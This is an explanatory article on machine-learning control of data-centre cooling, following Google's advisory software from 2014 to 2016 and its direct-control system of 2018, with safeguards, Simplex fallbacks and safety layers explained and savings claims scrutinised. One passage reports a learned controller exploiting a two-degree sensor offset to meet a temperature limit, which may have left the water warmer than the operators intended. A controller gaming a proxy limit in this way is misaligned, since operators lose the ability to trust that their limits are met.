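# Deployed AI optimisation of data-centre cooling, chip layout, power grids and logistics

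## How plants, chips and fleets were optimised before machine learning

Since 2014 companies have used machine learning to set temperatures in data-centre cooling plants, arrange blocks on computer chips, help operate parts of electricity grids and plan the movements of warehouse robots and delivery vans. Nearly all of this work is bounded optimisation, in which the software works towards a stated objective, such as the lowest energy use, by choosing from a fixed set of actions within limits that something other than the software enforces. Engineers' earlier methods were also bounded optimisation, which is easiest to see in cooling plants.

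### Loops and setpoints

A household thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the temperature someone has chosen (the setpoint), and switches the heater on or off according to the difference. Engineers call this a feedback loop because the result of each action comes back as the next measurement. The thermostat does not need a model of the house. If someone opens a window, the reading falls and the heater runs for longer. An on-off thermostat overshoots a little in both directions, so industrial loops usually adjust a valve or motor by an amount that depends on the size of the error and how long it has lasted.

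A large building has many such loops, and each needs a setpoint. ASHRAE's *Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, divides the work into two layers. In the lower layer, fast local controllers each hold one setpoint, for instance by opening a chilled-water valve until the air leaving a cooling coil reaches the right temperature. A slower supervisory layer picks the setpoints and decides which machines run. It has to be slower because the temperature can start to swing back and forth if a setpoint changes before the local loop has settled from the last change.

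In practice the upper layer has often done very little. *Building Energy Management System* (Barooah, 2019) described commercial systems in which people type in the setpoints, mostly using values chosen when the building opened. In many hot, humid places, air leaves the cooling coil at 55°F because that temperature became standard over decades of practice. The programming tools usually allow only simple rules, and one vendor's language still relied on GOTO statements. Barooah wrote that these controllers did not optimise at all and erred towards comfort, which matters far more to the people in charge than the energy bill does.

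### The path of heat through a chiller plant

In a data centre, almost all the heat comes from the computers. Air carries it from the room to a coil of pipes filled with chilled water. The water warms and flows to a chiller, a large refrigerator with an electric compressor, which moves the heat into a separate loop of condenser water. Pumps send the condenser water to an outdoor cooling tower, where fans draw air across it. Some of the water evaporates, and the heat leaves with the vapour. The tower cannot cool water below the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature that evaporation can reach at a given air temperature and humidity. When the weather is cold enough, some plants switch off the compressors and rely on the tower alone for cooling.

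A rise in heat load passes along this chain of loops. The coil valve opens, warmer water returns to the chiller, the compressor works harder, the condenser water heats up and the tower fans speed up. Each loop responds only to its own sensor. When the running chillers can no longer hold the chilled-water setpoint, the supervisory layer starts another.

Engineers control cooling plants with a Sequence of Operations, a set of rules for when to switch equipment on or off and which setpoints to use. One common rule sets the target temperature of the tower water a fixed amount above the outdoor wet-bulb temperature. Energy Code Ace's *NA7.5.16 Condenser Water Temperature Reset Controls Acceptance* gives an example of 7°F. It is hard to write a sequence that works well in every condition. *Data Driven Chiller Plant Energy Optimization with Domain Knowledge* (2018) notes that even three chillers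 can run in seven combinations, and each still requires a choice of pump and fan speeds. The best choice also depends on the weather and the load, and gradually changes as the equipment ages, according to Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*.

### Minimising an objective within limits

Choosing the settings well is a problem in constrained optimisation, and one line covers the general form:

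**minimise J(u), subject to g(u) = 0 and h(u) ≥ 0**

Here u is the list of settings the operator controls, and J is the objective. The equations g describe what physics and the job require, for example that the chillers together deliver exactly the cooling the building needs. The inequalities h are the limits.

A small calculation shows the trade-off between tower and chiller. One of ASHRAE's example plants has four chillers that draw about 330 kW each at full capacity and four tower fans that draw 40 kW each at high speed. Each extra degree Fahrenheit in the condenser water adds about 2% to chiller power, while fan power grows roughly with the cube of the airflow. Suppose, for illustration, that this plant runs at half load on a day with a wet-bulb temperature of 55°F, that its fans can run at any speed, and that its chillers together draw 660 kW when the fans run at full speed. The two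 variables are the airflow G, as a fraction of the maximum, and the temperature T, in °F, of the water leaving the tower. A simple tower model, also assumed, relates them as T = 50 + 8.5/G, and total power in kilowatts is then 160G³ + 660 + 13.2(T − 58.5).

| Airflow | Tower water | Fans | Chillers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58.5°F | 160 kW | 660 kW | 820 kW |
| 80% | 60.6°F | 82 kW | 688 kW | 770 kW |
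| 70% | 62.1°F | 55 kW | 708 kW | 763 kW |
| 57% | 65.0°F | 29 kW | 746 kW | 775 kW |
| 50% | 67.0°F | 20 kW | 772 kW | 792 kW |

The coldest water makes the chillers most efficient but gives the highest combined fan and chiller power in the table. The combined power is lowest near 70% airflow, where a small increase in fan power saves an equal amount of chiller power. *Towards a Systematic Survey for Carbon Neutral Data Centers* (2021) describes a controller that finds this minimum without a model of the plant. It adjusts the setpoint until it reaches the lowest point, which works because the curve has only one.

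Equipment limits can change the optimal setting. Many older chillers cannot take very cold condenser water because it makes lubricant migrate out of the compressor. *CCSM Measures for Central Chiller Plants* gives a minimum of 65°F for chillers made before 1999 and 55°F for newer ones. The optimum of 62°F is therefore allowed only with newer chillers. For older ones, the best permitted setting is the 65°F minimum, which requires slowing the fans to 57% and uses 12 kW more power.

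A cap on fan speed is an action constraint, which software can check before it sends a command. The water temperature limit is an observation constraint, because a thermometer shows the result only after the fans have acted. A controller can respect that limit in advance only by predicting what its command will do. About every fifteen minutes, ASHRAE's procedure for tower fans compares the water temperature with its low and high limits. If the reading is outside them, the procedure moves the airflow one step in the safe direction. It calculates a near-optimal airflow only when the temperature is acceptable.

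In this example, the simple rule of seven degrees above wet-bulb gives 62°F, almost exactly the optimum. The curve is also flat at the bottom, so a setting that is somewhat off is nearly as good. ASHRAE cites a study of buildings that make ice at night to cool themselves by day, in which a rule-based controller came within about 3% of the lowest possible monthly electricity cost, on average. An optimiser can improve little on rules that good in any single trade-off. It can save much more in a neglected plant, and could do so long before machine learning. ASHRAE reports energy savings of 18 to 23% in San Francisco office towers from a real-time optimiser that its designer published in 1988 and 1994. Any such percentage depends heavily on the baseline, the existing method it is measured against, which ASHRAE's account does not state.

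### Planning, searching and learning

The tower example concerns a single moment. Ice storage is harder because ice made tonight changes the best action tomorrow afternoon, and the best plan depends on future weather and prices. Model-predictive control (MPC) handles this by using a model to find the best sequence of actions for the coming hours, carrying out only the first, then taking new measurements and planning again. ASHRAE describes one such controller for ice storage that planned a day ahead and could replan every half hour.

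Model predictive control (MPC) began at Shell in the late 1970s, according to *Predictive Control from Practice to Theory*, a 2008 talk to chemical engineers. Badgwell and Qin reported in *Model-Predictive Control in Practice* that it had gained the most acceptance in refineries and chemical plants. Their definition of MPC in *Industrial Model Predictive Control* (2002) includes an explicit model of the process, which someone has to build and keep accurate. In buildings, Barooah noted, the controller also needs forecasts of how many people will be inside and how much heat they will give off, which are much harder to get than a weather forecast.

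Chip layout and delivery routing are hard for a different reason, which is the number of possible arrangements. A van with 20 stops can visit them in more than two quintillion orders, too many for any computer to try. Simulated annealing, a search method from the early 1980s, starts with any order and makes a small random change, such as swapping two stops. If the route gets shorter, the program keeps the change. It also keeps some changes that make the route longer, often at the beginning but rarely towards the end. Accepting worse routes early on lets the search escape arrangements that no single swap can improve but that are still far from the best. The method needs a fast way to score any candidate, but no past data or forecast. It does not guarantee that a run of practical length will find the best arrangement.

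Reinforcement learning (RL) software records the state of a system, the action taken and what followed, and uses many such records to estimate which actions give the best long-run reward. For a cooling plant, the reward can be the negative of the energy used. As Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, dynamic programming, the standard exact method in classical planning, requires a model of how the system moves from one state to the next, whereas RL works from sampled transitions. For a building, this can spare engineers from writing and maintaining a detailed physical model, which was one reason Luo and colleagues chose RL.

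RL needs many samples, which must come from the real plant or from a simulator that somebody has built and trusts. Rawat also lists RL's sensitivity to small implementation choices and notes that the algorithm can settle on a poor policy without any sign that it has done so. As late as 2019, Barooah described RL for buildings as a little-explored option.

### When the number or the model is wrong

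All of these methods minimise a given number, often a proxy objective, which is a quantity that is easy to compute and stands in for the outcome people want. Sometimes a proxy is hard to avoid, as in chip layout, where fully evaluating every candidate would take too long. Programs that place the large blocks therefore score each layout on quick estimates, such as the length of wire it will need.

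Proxies can mislead even when no software is involved. A cooling tower with a low "approach" delivers water close to the wet-bulb temperature, which helps the chiller, and one utility paid its customers to install such towers. According to *Take it to the Limit, Or Just Halfway*, an article on the website of the equipment maker Trane, the utility realised that a tower could achieve a low approach by using more fan power, which could increase the plant's total energy consumption. It then capped fan horsepower, adding a constraint to the formula above while keeping the same proxy.

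Limits can be proxies too, since a limit on water temperature is in practice a limit on one sensor's reading. In a plant that Luo and colleagues controlled, the supply water had to stay at or below 45°F on a master sensor, but a chiller's own sensor read two degrees higher. Their software learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the master reading to 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is correct if the chiller's sensor was at fault, but if the master sensor was reading low, the water was warmer than the operators intended.

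A learned model can also be badly wrong about settings that rarely occur in its data. Conventional controllers make this likely, because a fixed sequence of rules gives the same response to the same conditions for months, and its records contain almost no evidence of what another response would have done. Luo and colleagues trained a neural network on such records and found that its predictions often depended only on the weather and the load, not on the controller's actions. The predictions were accurate but useless for choosing what to do. Optimisation makes the problem worse, because a program that searches thousands of settings for the lowest predicted energy use will tend to pick ones where the model underestimates it. ASHRAE's older remedy was for staff to vary the fan settings deliberately, wait for the power to settle each time and record the result. This provides the missing evidence,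 but it means running a working plant at settings that may be poor.

### Who acts on the answer

The harm a wrong answer can do depends on how it is used. In advisory mode, the software recommends a setting and a person decides whether to use it. Google's first cooling software worked this way. The operator can reject a suggestion that looks wrong, but only if they read each one carefully.

Under direct control, the software's commands reach the equipment without a person approving each one. The technology for this existed before learned controllers. BACnet, a standard communication protocol for buildings, lets several programs send commands with different priorities to the same device, which carries out the highest-priority one. An outside optimiser can therefore override the ordinary control rules while they keep running, ready to take over when someone switches the optimiser off. A bad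 command still takes effect at once, so protection depends on limits and automatic checks set up beforehand.

Software can also produce a design, such as the placement of blocks on a chip. Engineers then have weeks to route the wires, check timing and compare the layout with one from another method. A poor layout wastes only time and computing power if they find the fault before manufacture.

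## Google's cooling software advises the operators, 2014 to 2016

Google's first machine-learning software for cooling predicted how efficient a data centre would be, and the staff made every decision. Jim Gao, a mechanical engineer on Google's data-centre team, built it during the working hours that the company let employees spend on their own projects. He described the method in the 2014 paper *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*.

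The model predicts power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy its computers use. The ideal is 1.0, and anything above that is overhead. At a PUE of 1.12, cooling, electrical losses and everything else use 120 kWh for each 1,000 kWh the computers use. Google's average had fallen to about 1.12 by 2013 and nearly levelled off, because the company had already made the well-known improvements. Gao looked for further savings in sensor data that operators rarely used for anything but monitoring.

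### Fitting a model to two years of records

The model takes nineteen inputs. Two measure the load from computing and network equipment, and six describe the weather. The other eleven describe the cooling plant, including how many chillers, towers and pumps are running, how fast the pumps turn and the setpoint for the water leaving the towers.

These numbers pass through a neural network with five layers of 50 units. Each unit multiplies the values from the layer before by a set of weights, adds them up and puts the total through an S-shaped curve. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between predicted and recorded PUE, with a small penalty on large weights to keep the network from memorising noise. Gao had 184,435 records taken five minutes apart, or nearly two years of operation. He trained the network on 70% of them and kept the rest to check its predictions. The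 network was small, with about 11,000 weights, and ran on a single server.

The predictions for the test records were off by 0.004 on average, which is 0.4% of a PUE of 1.1. Joe Kava, Google's vice president for data centres, therefore called the models "99.6 percent accurate" in *Better data centers through machine learning* (2014). That figure makes the models look more accurate than they are, because PUE cannot fall below 1.0 and only the overhead above that has to be predicted. An error of 0.004 is 4% of an overhead of 0.1.

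The test was also easier than it looks, because Gao shuffled the records before dividing them, to avoid favouring older or newer data. Most test records therefore had a very similar record in the training set, taken five or ten minutes earlier or later. The low error shows that the network could make accurate predictions for conditions similar to those in its training data. It is weaker evidence about unfamiliar weather or settings, which matter most to anyone seeking a better way to run the plant. Even in this test, the error grew when PUE rose above 1.14, where records were scarce.

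### Trying settings on paper

To test a setting, Gao changed one input, held the other eighteen fixed and read off the predicted PUE. The heat content of the outdoor air had the largest effect, followed by the computing load, and cooling operators control neither. The tower water setpoint also mattered. Gao's main example is a 3°F change in the temperature of the water supplied to the server floor.

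The model predicted that the warmer water would lower PUE by about 0.005. Google then ran a plant with the warmer water for three weeks and compared it with a year and a half at the old temperature, using only periods with similar load and wet-bulb temperature. Average PUE was about 0.005 lower when the towers were cooling alone, but not when the chillers were also running. Gao attributed this to the chillers starting only after the towers have reached full capacity, when a warmer setpoint no longer lets the fans slow down. A saving of 0.005 is less than half a percent of the site's energy and about as large as the model's typical error on a single record. Random errors largely cancel over three weeks, so the result is believable, but it comes from one before-and-after comparison.

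In another case, electrical work forced a site to divert about 40% of its server traffic elsewhere for several days. Staff used the model and their own knowledge of the plant to choose new cooling settings, and PUE was about 0.02 lower than with the previous settings. The model also helped staff find faulty data. At some sites, recorded PUE exceeded the prediction by 0.02 to 0.1 whenever the site burned natural gas, and staff traced this to gas meters that reported in different units.

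The Register (2014) pointed out that neural networks had already been used to monitor data centres. Google planned to use them only to advise its engineers. "I still want our engineers to review the recommendations," Kava said in Data Center Knowledge's *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency* (2014).

By that November Google was reporting larger savings. Kava and Gao told an industry conference that cooling energy had fallen by 8 to 25%, with an average of 15%, according to notes by O'Hara (2014), *Google's Focus on Performance improves Data Center PUE 8 - 25%*. The title wrongly applies the range to PUE, which cannot fall below 1, whereas a 25% cut from 1.12 would give 0.84. Gao also said the team had picked the first site for its clean data, so the early results may not represent the whole fleet.

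### Predicting the next hour

In 2016 Gao watched AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat a champion at the board game Go. He emailed Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, suggesting that a cooling plant could be treated as a game too, with a score, moves and rules. Gao told this story years later in Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra's Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, when he was running a company that sells cooling software.

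The two teams announced their results that July. Evans and Gao (2016) explained in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that the new system used an ensemble, meaning several neural networks that make the same prediction independently. These networks estimated average future PUE, whereas the 2014 model had estimated PUE under a given set of conditions. Two further ensembles predicted the data centre's temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended action would not push either past its operating limit.

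*Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a patent that DeepMind filed in January 2017, describes the software in more detail, though it covers many possible versions and may not match the one Google used. The software first lists combinations of settings. For a valve, it considers 21 positions from closed to open, in steps of 5%. It then discards every combination for which the temperature or pressure networks predict a violation, and ranks the rest by predicted PUE. Five settings with 21 choices each make about four million combinations, so a complete list is practical only when there are few settings.

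The ranking also accounts for how much the networks' predictions differ. Each network learns from a different random sample of the records, so the predictions tend to spread apart where data are thin. In the cautious version, the software adds a multiple of that spread to the average prediction. Suppose combination A has an average predicted PUE of 1.100 and a spread of 0.010, while B has 1.104 and 0.002. With a multiple of one, A scores 1.110 and B scores 1.106, so the software recommends B even though A has the lower average. This counters an optimiser's tendency to pick settings where its model predicts too low a PUE. An exploratory version subtracts the spread instead and recommends A, to gather data that the records lack.

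PUE was still a proxy objective because, as Gao had noted in 2014, a ratio does not measure a site's total energy use. Server fans usually count as computing load. At a site with 1,000 kW of computing load and 120 kW of overhead, warmer air might save 10 kW in the cooling plant but make the fans draw 20 kW more. Total power would rise from 1,120 to 1,130 kW, yet PUE would fall from 1.12 to about 1.11. Evans and Gao did not report total energy alongside PUE, so readers cannot tell whether anything like this happened.

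The software ran in advisory mode. Operators vetted its recommendations and carried them out themselves, according to Gamble and Gao's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), and Gao has since said the same of the pilot. Press reports overstated the software's authority. Bloomberg's *Google Cuts Its Giant Electricity Bill With DeepMind-Powered AI* (2016) described it as in control of parts of the data centres and quoted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, as saying it controlled about 120 variables. Google's own graph was labelled "ML Control".

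### The 40% and the 15%

The published evidence is a graph of PUE at one live data centre on what Evans and Gao called "a typical day of testing". PUE drops sharply when staff begin following the recommendations, stays low, and jumps back up when they stop. Switching the advice on and off within a day is sensible because the building and its equipment stay the same, and the return to the old level makes a coincidence less likely. But weather and computing load can still change during the day, and one day chosen by the developers does not give an average.

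Evans and Gao claimed that the system could "consistently achieve a 40 percent reduction" in cooling energy, although they had written "up to 40 percent" in their opening paragraphs. They equated this with a 15% reduction in PUE overhead, after allowing for electrical losses and other inefficiencies outside the cooling system. They added that the site had reached its lowest PUE ever.

The 15% applies only to the overhead. Take an illustrative site with a PUE of 1.12. If a 40% cut in cooling energy removes 15% of the overhead, cooling must make up 37.5% of that overhead, which gives these amounts of energy per unit used by the computers:

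| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cooling | 0.045 | 0.027 |
| Other overhead | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Total (PUE) | 1.120 | 1.102 |

The site saves 0.018 out of 1.120, or about 1.6% of its total energy.

eWeek's *Google Uses AI to Save Energy in Its Data Centers* (2016) nevertheless reported a 15% cut in "overall energy usage". At this PUE that is impossible, since the entire overhead is less than 11% of the total and the software did not reduce the computers' own consumption. Bloomberg called the 15% an improvement in PUE itself, which would take 1.12 down to 0.95, below the minimum of 1.0.

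Hassabis told Bloomberg that the system had cut the data centres' power use by several percentage points, which would fit a less efficient site. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey put cooling at around 10% of a data centre's energy use in *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), so a 40% cut in cooling energy would save about 4% of the total. Google did not publish the test site's PUE, so either figure could be right for that site.

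Even a 1.6% saving would be worth roughly $2 million to $3 million a year to Google if data centres used all of the company's electricity and every one of them achieved that saving. This estimate uses Bloomberg's figures of 4.4 million MWh for Google's electricity use in 2014 and $25 to $40 per MWh for typical prices. Bloomberg suggested that Google could save hundreds of millions of dollars over several years, but it assumed a 10% saving.

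Evans and Gao did not give the number of sites or the length of the test, though Gao later spoke of "a couple of data centers". DeepMind's researchers had joined the work only "over the past few months", so the joint system cannot have run through a full year of weather. The announcement includes no correction for weather or load, though Gao had made one for his three-week trial in 2014, and it does not describe the baseline settings. Evans and Gao promised to publish an explanation of their methods, but two years later much of Google's data was still unpublished, according to Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and Deepmind Take 2* (2018). The 40% figure comes from live operation, but it remains the developers' own claim and outsiders cannot check it.

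### The work of following advice

Gao recalled looking at recommendations with plant operators at a Google site in Iowa. All of them thought the recommendations were wrong, but they tried them anyway, and energy use fell. Gao has a commercial interest in the story, but it illustrates a real difficulty with human review, because an operator who rejects every suggestion that looks wrong will also block some of the best ones. The Iowa staff could risk experimenting because, by Gao's account, the advice stayed within the plant's existing limits on temperatures, minimum pump speeds and how quickly a chiller could start or stop.

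Some of the advice made sense once people had seen it work. Operators told Google they had learned to spread the cooling load over more equipment, Gamble and Gao reported. For tower fans, this saves energy because a fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed. Two identical fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed and together use about a quarter of the power. Gao's 2014 model had already shown PUE falling as more towers ran.

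Staff could adopt a general lesson like that once, but the rest of the saving depended on following new instructions as weather and load changed. In the pilot, these instructions arrived by email. Gao said operators checked for messages about every fifteen minutes, then entered the settings by hand. They grew tired of this and had other work to do. Manual entry also led to errors and limited how often and how finely they could adjust the plant. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, told DataCentreNews UK that automation later allowed smaller, more frequent adjustments with fewer mistakes.

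The operators told Google that the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work. By August 2018 Google had let the software send commands directly to the cooling plant at several data centres.

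## Google's software takes direct control of cooling, 2018

When the cooling software only gave advice, an operator read each recommendation before acting on it. Direct control removed that check, so Google needed other safeguards against bad commands. Gamble and Gao listed eight when they announced the new system in August 2018, and they outlined how the software made its decisions.

### One five-minute cycle

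The software ran on cloud servers. Every five minutes it collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect future energy use and temperature. The software discarded any combination that it predicted would break a safety constraint, and any whose prediction was too uncertain. From the rest it chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use and sent it to the data centre, where the local control system checked the settings against its own constraints before applying them.

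In an example with invented numbers, the software has four combinations of settings to choose from and must keep the room below 27°C. Combination A has the lowest predicted power, 300 kW, but a predicted room temperature of 27.5°C, so the software drops it. B would use 310 kW at a safe temperature, but the networks' predictions for it differ widely, so the software drops it as well. C and D pass both tests, and the software sends C because it would use 325 kW and D would use 340 kW. If C includes a pump speed below the site's minimum, the local system rejects it. Gamble and Gao did not explain what the plant did after a rejection.

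Gamble and Gao wrote that the software calculated its confidence in every possible action, of which there were billions. For example, seven settings with 21 positions each would give 1.8 billion combinations, and scoring them all within five minutes would take six million predictions a second. Luo and colleagues reported that DeepMind's later software for commercial buildings scored a sample of 100,000 actions, and Google's data-centre software may have done something similar.

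### Eight safeguards

The table lists the eight mechanisms, the failure each guards against, and whether it still helps when the learned model is entirely wrong. Gamble and Gao describe most of the mechanisms in only a line each, so some of the failures listed are inferences from what the mechanism does.

| Mechanism | Failure it guards against | With an entirely wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Choosing settings that the networks cannot predict well | No help |
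| Two-layer verification | Sending or accepting a command outside the limits | Works for limits on commands |
| Continuous monitoring | A permitted command that has a harmful effect | Works |
| Automatic failover | Delay before anyone reacts to a violation | Works |
| Smooth transfer | A sudden jump in settings at the handover | Works |
| Constant communication | A lost link that leaves old settings in place | Works |
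| Rule-based fallback | Having nothing else to run the plant | Works |
| Human override | Trouble that no automatic check covers | Works if someone notices in time |

Uncertainty estimation fails in this case because it relies on the model's own predictions. Networks trained on data from the same faulty sensor can all make the same wrong prediction, and because they agree, the estimated uncertainty is low.

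In two-layer verification, the cloud software checked its chosen actions against the operators' list of constraints, and the local system checked the instructions again on arrival. The second check can catch an error in the cloud's list or a command that changed on the way. Without the model, both checks can enforce action constraints, such as a minimum pump speed, but not observation constraints, such as a limit on a room's temperature twenty minutes later.

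Monitoring dealt with those cases by comparing sensor readings with the limits while the software was in control. If a reading broke a limit, the system switched automatically to what Gamble and Gao called a "neutral state", which they did not define. The fallback controller used the site's ordinary rules, which had run the plant before.

Switching controllers also carries a risk. Suppose the software is holding the tower water at 60°F and the rules would set it to 68°F. If the setpoint jumps eight degrees at once, the fans slow abruptly, the chillers have to work harder and the feedback loops can start to oscillate. A smooth transfer changes the settings gradually.

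The software and the plant were in different places, so if the link between them failed, the plant could keep using settings chosen for a cool morning into a hot afternoon. The communication safeguard was a regular signal between the two, which let the site detect the failure and return to its own rules.

Operators could also turn off AI control at any time, and their commands overrode the software's. This let them respond to events nobody had listed in advance, such as a leaking pipe or a technician working on a pump. But it required somebody to be paying attention, and Google had automated the plant partly because operators found constant attention tiring.

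All eight mechanisms protect the equipment and the servers, but none checks that the plant saves energy. In the cooling-tower example at the start, running the fans at full speed uses 57 kW more than the best setting but stays within every limit. An inaccurate model could keep the fans at full speed all day, and staff would find out only by comparing energy use. Most of the mechanisms also rely on the same plant sensors, so a thermometer that reads low would cause errors in both the monitor and the fallback rules.

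Gamble and Gao called the system safe and dependable but did not publish the number of violations, failovers or overrides, so outsiders can judge the design of its safeguards but not how often the plant needed them.

### A simple controller in reserve

Keeping a simple controller ready to replace a complex one is an established method in safety engineering. The computer scientist Lui Sha explained the reasoning in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", and engineers call the design the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) described it as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. According to slides by Foo, Sha found in the article that building several different versions of the same software could make a system either more or less reliable, and that a simple, reliable core mattered more.

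Sha (2008) explained the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with two sorting programs. Engineers have proved that the slow one is correct, while the fast one is too complicated to verify. The system runs the fast program but allows it only to rearrange the items, never to add, delete or change any. The system then checks in one quick pass whether the list is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the output is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

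A control command is harder to check, because there may be no quick test for the right fan speed. Sha's solution was to check the state the command would lead to. The monitor rejects any command that might make the system unstable and accepts the rest, including poor ones. Sha's example from practice was the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws developed for the 747, which had been flying for more than 25 years. The normal controller was supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the secondary one could handle.

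Google's system had similar parts: a learned controller, a monitor and a set of trusted fallback rules. It also partly met Sha's requirement that faults in the complex software must not corrupt the simple part, because the rules ran on site while the neural networks ran in the cloud.

The timing of the switch is less clear. Simplex has to switch while the simple controller can still recover, but Gamble and Gao described a failover after the software had violated a constraint. Suppose servers must stay below 27°C, the room warms by 0.2°C a minute when cooling is inadequate, and an extra chiller takes five minutes to start. The room will warm by another degree after the switch, so the fallback rules must take over before it reaches 26°C. Operators can arrange this by giving the software a tighter limit than the servers need, but Gamble and Gao did not say how much margin Google allowed.

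Deciding when to switch controllers is still the hard part of Simplex. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) adds that a safe rule can only be as good as the estimate of which states the backup controller can recover from. Underestimating that region makes the backup take over too often and leaves the better controller underused, while overestimating it makes the backup take over too late. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) added a second trigger to cover certain software and physical failures, which switches controllers when a separate monitor detects too much uncertainty.

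*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup controller does not have to be as good as the one it replaces. This suits cooling plants, because their ordinary rules may waste energy, but operators have years of experience with them in all kinds of weather.

### Moving a command to the nearest safe one

In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018), Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind, proposed a "safety layer" that replaces an unsafe command with the nearest one predicted to be safe. This can be less wasteful than rejecting a whole command when only a small part of it is unsafe. The researchers gave data-centre cooling as an example of where such a method was needed, but they tested it only in simulation and did not say that Google's plants used it.

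The layer needs a prediction for each quantity that has a limit, such as a temperature. If c is the current reading and a is the list of commands, the predicted next reading is c + g·a. The numbers in g give the effect of each command under present conditions, and a small neural network learns them from records. Let μ be the command that the main controller proposes and C the limit. The safety layer then solves this problem:

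**minimise ½‖a − μ‖², subject to cᵢ + gᵢ·a ≤ Cᵢ for every limit i**

The expression ‖a − μ‖ is the distance between the new command and the proposed one. Dalal and colleagues assumed that at most one limit forces a change at any moment, which reduces the solution to simple arithmetic:

**a = μ − λg, where λ = max(0, (c + g·μ − C) / (g·g))**

The numerator is the amount by which the proposed command would exceed the limit. If the command would be within the limit, λ is zero and the command goes through unchanged.

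In an invented example, an aisle between server racks is at 25.0°C and its limit is 26.0°C. The controller's initial command would save energy by slowing the fans by 30 percentage points and closing the water valve by 20. In steps of ten points, this command is μ = (3, 2). The model predicts that each fan step will warm the aisle by 0.3°C and each valve step by 0.4°C, so g = (0.3, 0.4). The command would therefore add 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7°C and bring the aisle to 26.7°C, 0.7°C over the limit. Since g·g = 0.25, λ = 0.7 / 0.25 = 2.8. The corrected command is μ − λg = (3 − 0.84, 2 − 1.12) = (2.16, 0.88). This slows the fans by 21.6 points and closes the valve by 8.8, which brings the predicted temperature to 26.0°C.

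The nearest safe command can use more energy than other safe commands, because the formula gives a ten-point change in the fans the same weight as a ten-point change in the valve, even if one saves much more energy. The correction also depends on the accuracy of g. If both settings have one and a half times the predicted effect, the corrected command warms the aisle to 26.5°C. In this example the model also predicts no warming when the controller changes nothing, so it would miss the effect of a sudden rise in computing load.

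Dalal and colleagues tried the method on four simulated tasks. In two, software had to keep a ball close to a moving target without leaving a box, and in the other two it had to steer a spaceship to a target without touching a wall. An RL program learned each task ten times with the safety layer and never crossed a boundary. Programs that received a penalty for getting too close to the boundary crossed it often, at every safety margin the team tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the version with the safety layer learned to reach the target reliably.

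The zero needs some qualification. The layer started correcting commands some distance inside the real boundary, and it had learned g beforehand from 1,000 runs of random actions in each task, which ended early if the object crossed a boundary. A real plant would need some other protection during this data collection. The assumption that only one limit matters at a time may also fail in a cooling plant, where temperature and pressure can reach their limits together. Dalal and colleagues noted that a general solver could handle several limits but would need more computation.

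The choice of training data mattered more than the model's accuracy. When the random program kept one action for a whole run instead of picking a new one at every step, the model predicted more accurately but the safety layer worked less well. The models that Luo and colleagues trained on rule-based records had the same weakness.

A safety layer can work with a fallback controller. Dalal and colleagues described real plants in which a cautious controller takes over near a limit and stays in charge until the system is well clear of it. They saw the layer's practical value in making these expensive takeovers rarer. *ActSafe* (2024), a later method for learning safely, has a mathematical guarantee that holds if the system's behaviour meets certain smoothness conditions. In complex simulated tasks with camera input, it greatly reduced violations but did not eliminate them.

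### From 12% to about 30%

Gamble and Gao measured the results in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, where a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removed. They reported a 12% improvement when direct control began and about 30% nine months later. A plant using 0.60 kW per ton would drop to 0.53 and then to 0.42. At the illustrative site with a PUE of 1.12, where cooling takes about 4% of the total energy, a 30% cut in cooling energy would save about 1.2% of the total.

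The baseline was historical performance before AI control. Measuring energy per ton of cooling accounts for the amount of heat removed, but not for the weather. Cooling towers cool water more easily on cold days, so energy per ton can fall without any change in control. Maintenance can also lower it, since a chiller becomes more efficient once staff clean its heat exchangers, as Luo and colleagues noted. Staff had also learned better habits from the advisory software, so if the baseline came from before 2016, part of the 30% came from those habits. Gamble and Gao did not give the baseline's dates, the number of sites or any correction for weather.

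A stronger test would alternate between the software and the old rules at the same site, as Luo and colleagues did daily in their later trials. Google could have run such a test in 2018, because its system could already hand control back to the rules.

Gamble and Gao attributed the rising savings to more data. Their graph runs from September 2017 to July 2018 and shows performance improving as the number of training examples grows from about 12 million to more than 80 million. This correlation does not show that more data caused the improvement, particularly as the seasons were also changing and engineers may have been improving the software. The figures are also hard to interpret. At one snapshot every five minutes, a single site would need more than 600 years to produce that many new examples, so an "example" must be smaller than a snapshot. The performance line is a trailing twelve-month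 figure, although direct control had run for less than a year. If each point averages all the months since launch, the saving in the final month must have been above 40% to raise the average so much.

The operators' observations offer some evidence that the improvement was real. Dan Fuenffinger, the Google operator, said the software had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. This fits the physics of the cooling tower, and rules that aim for the same water temperature all year would miss that saving.

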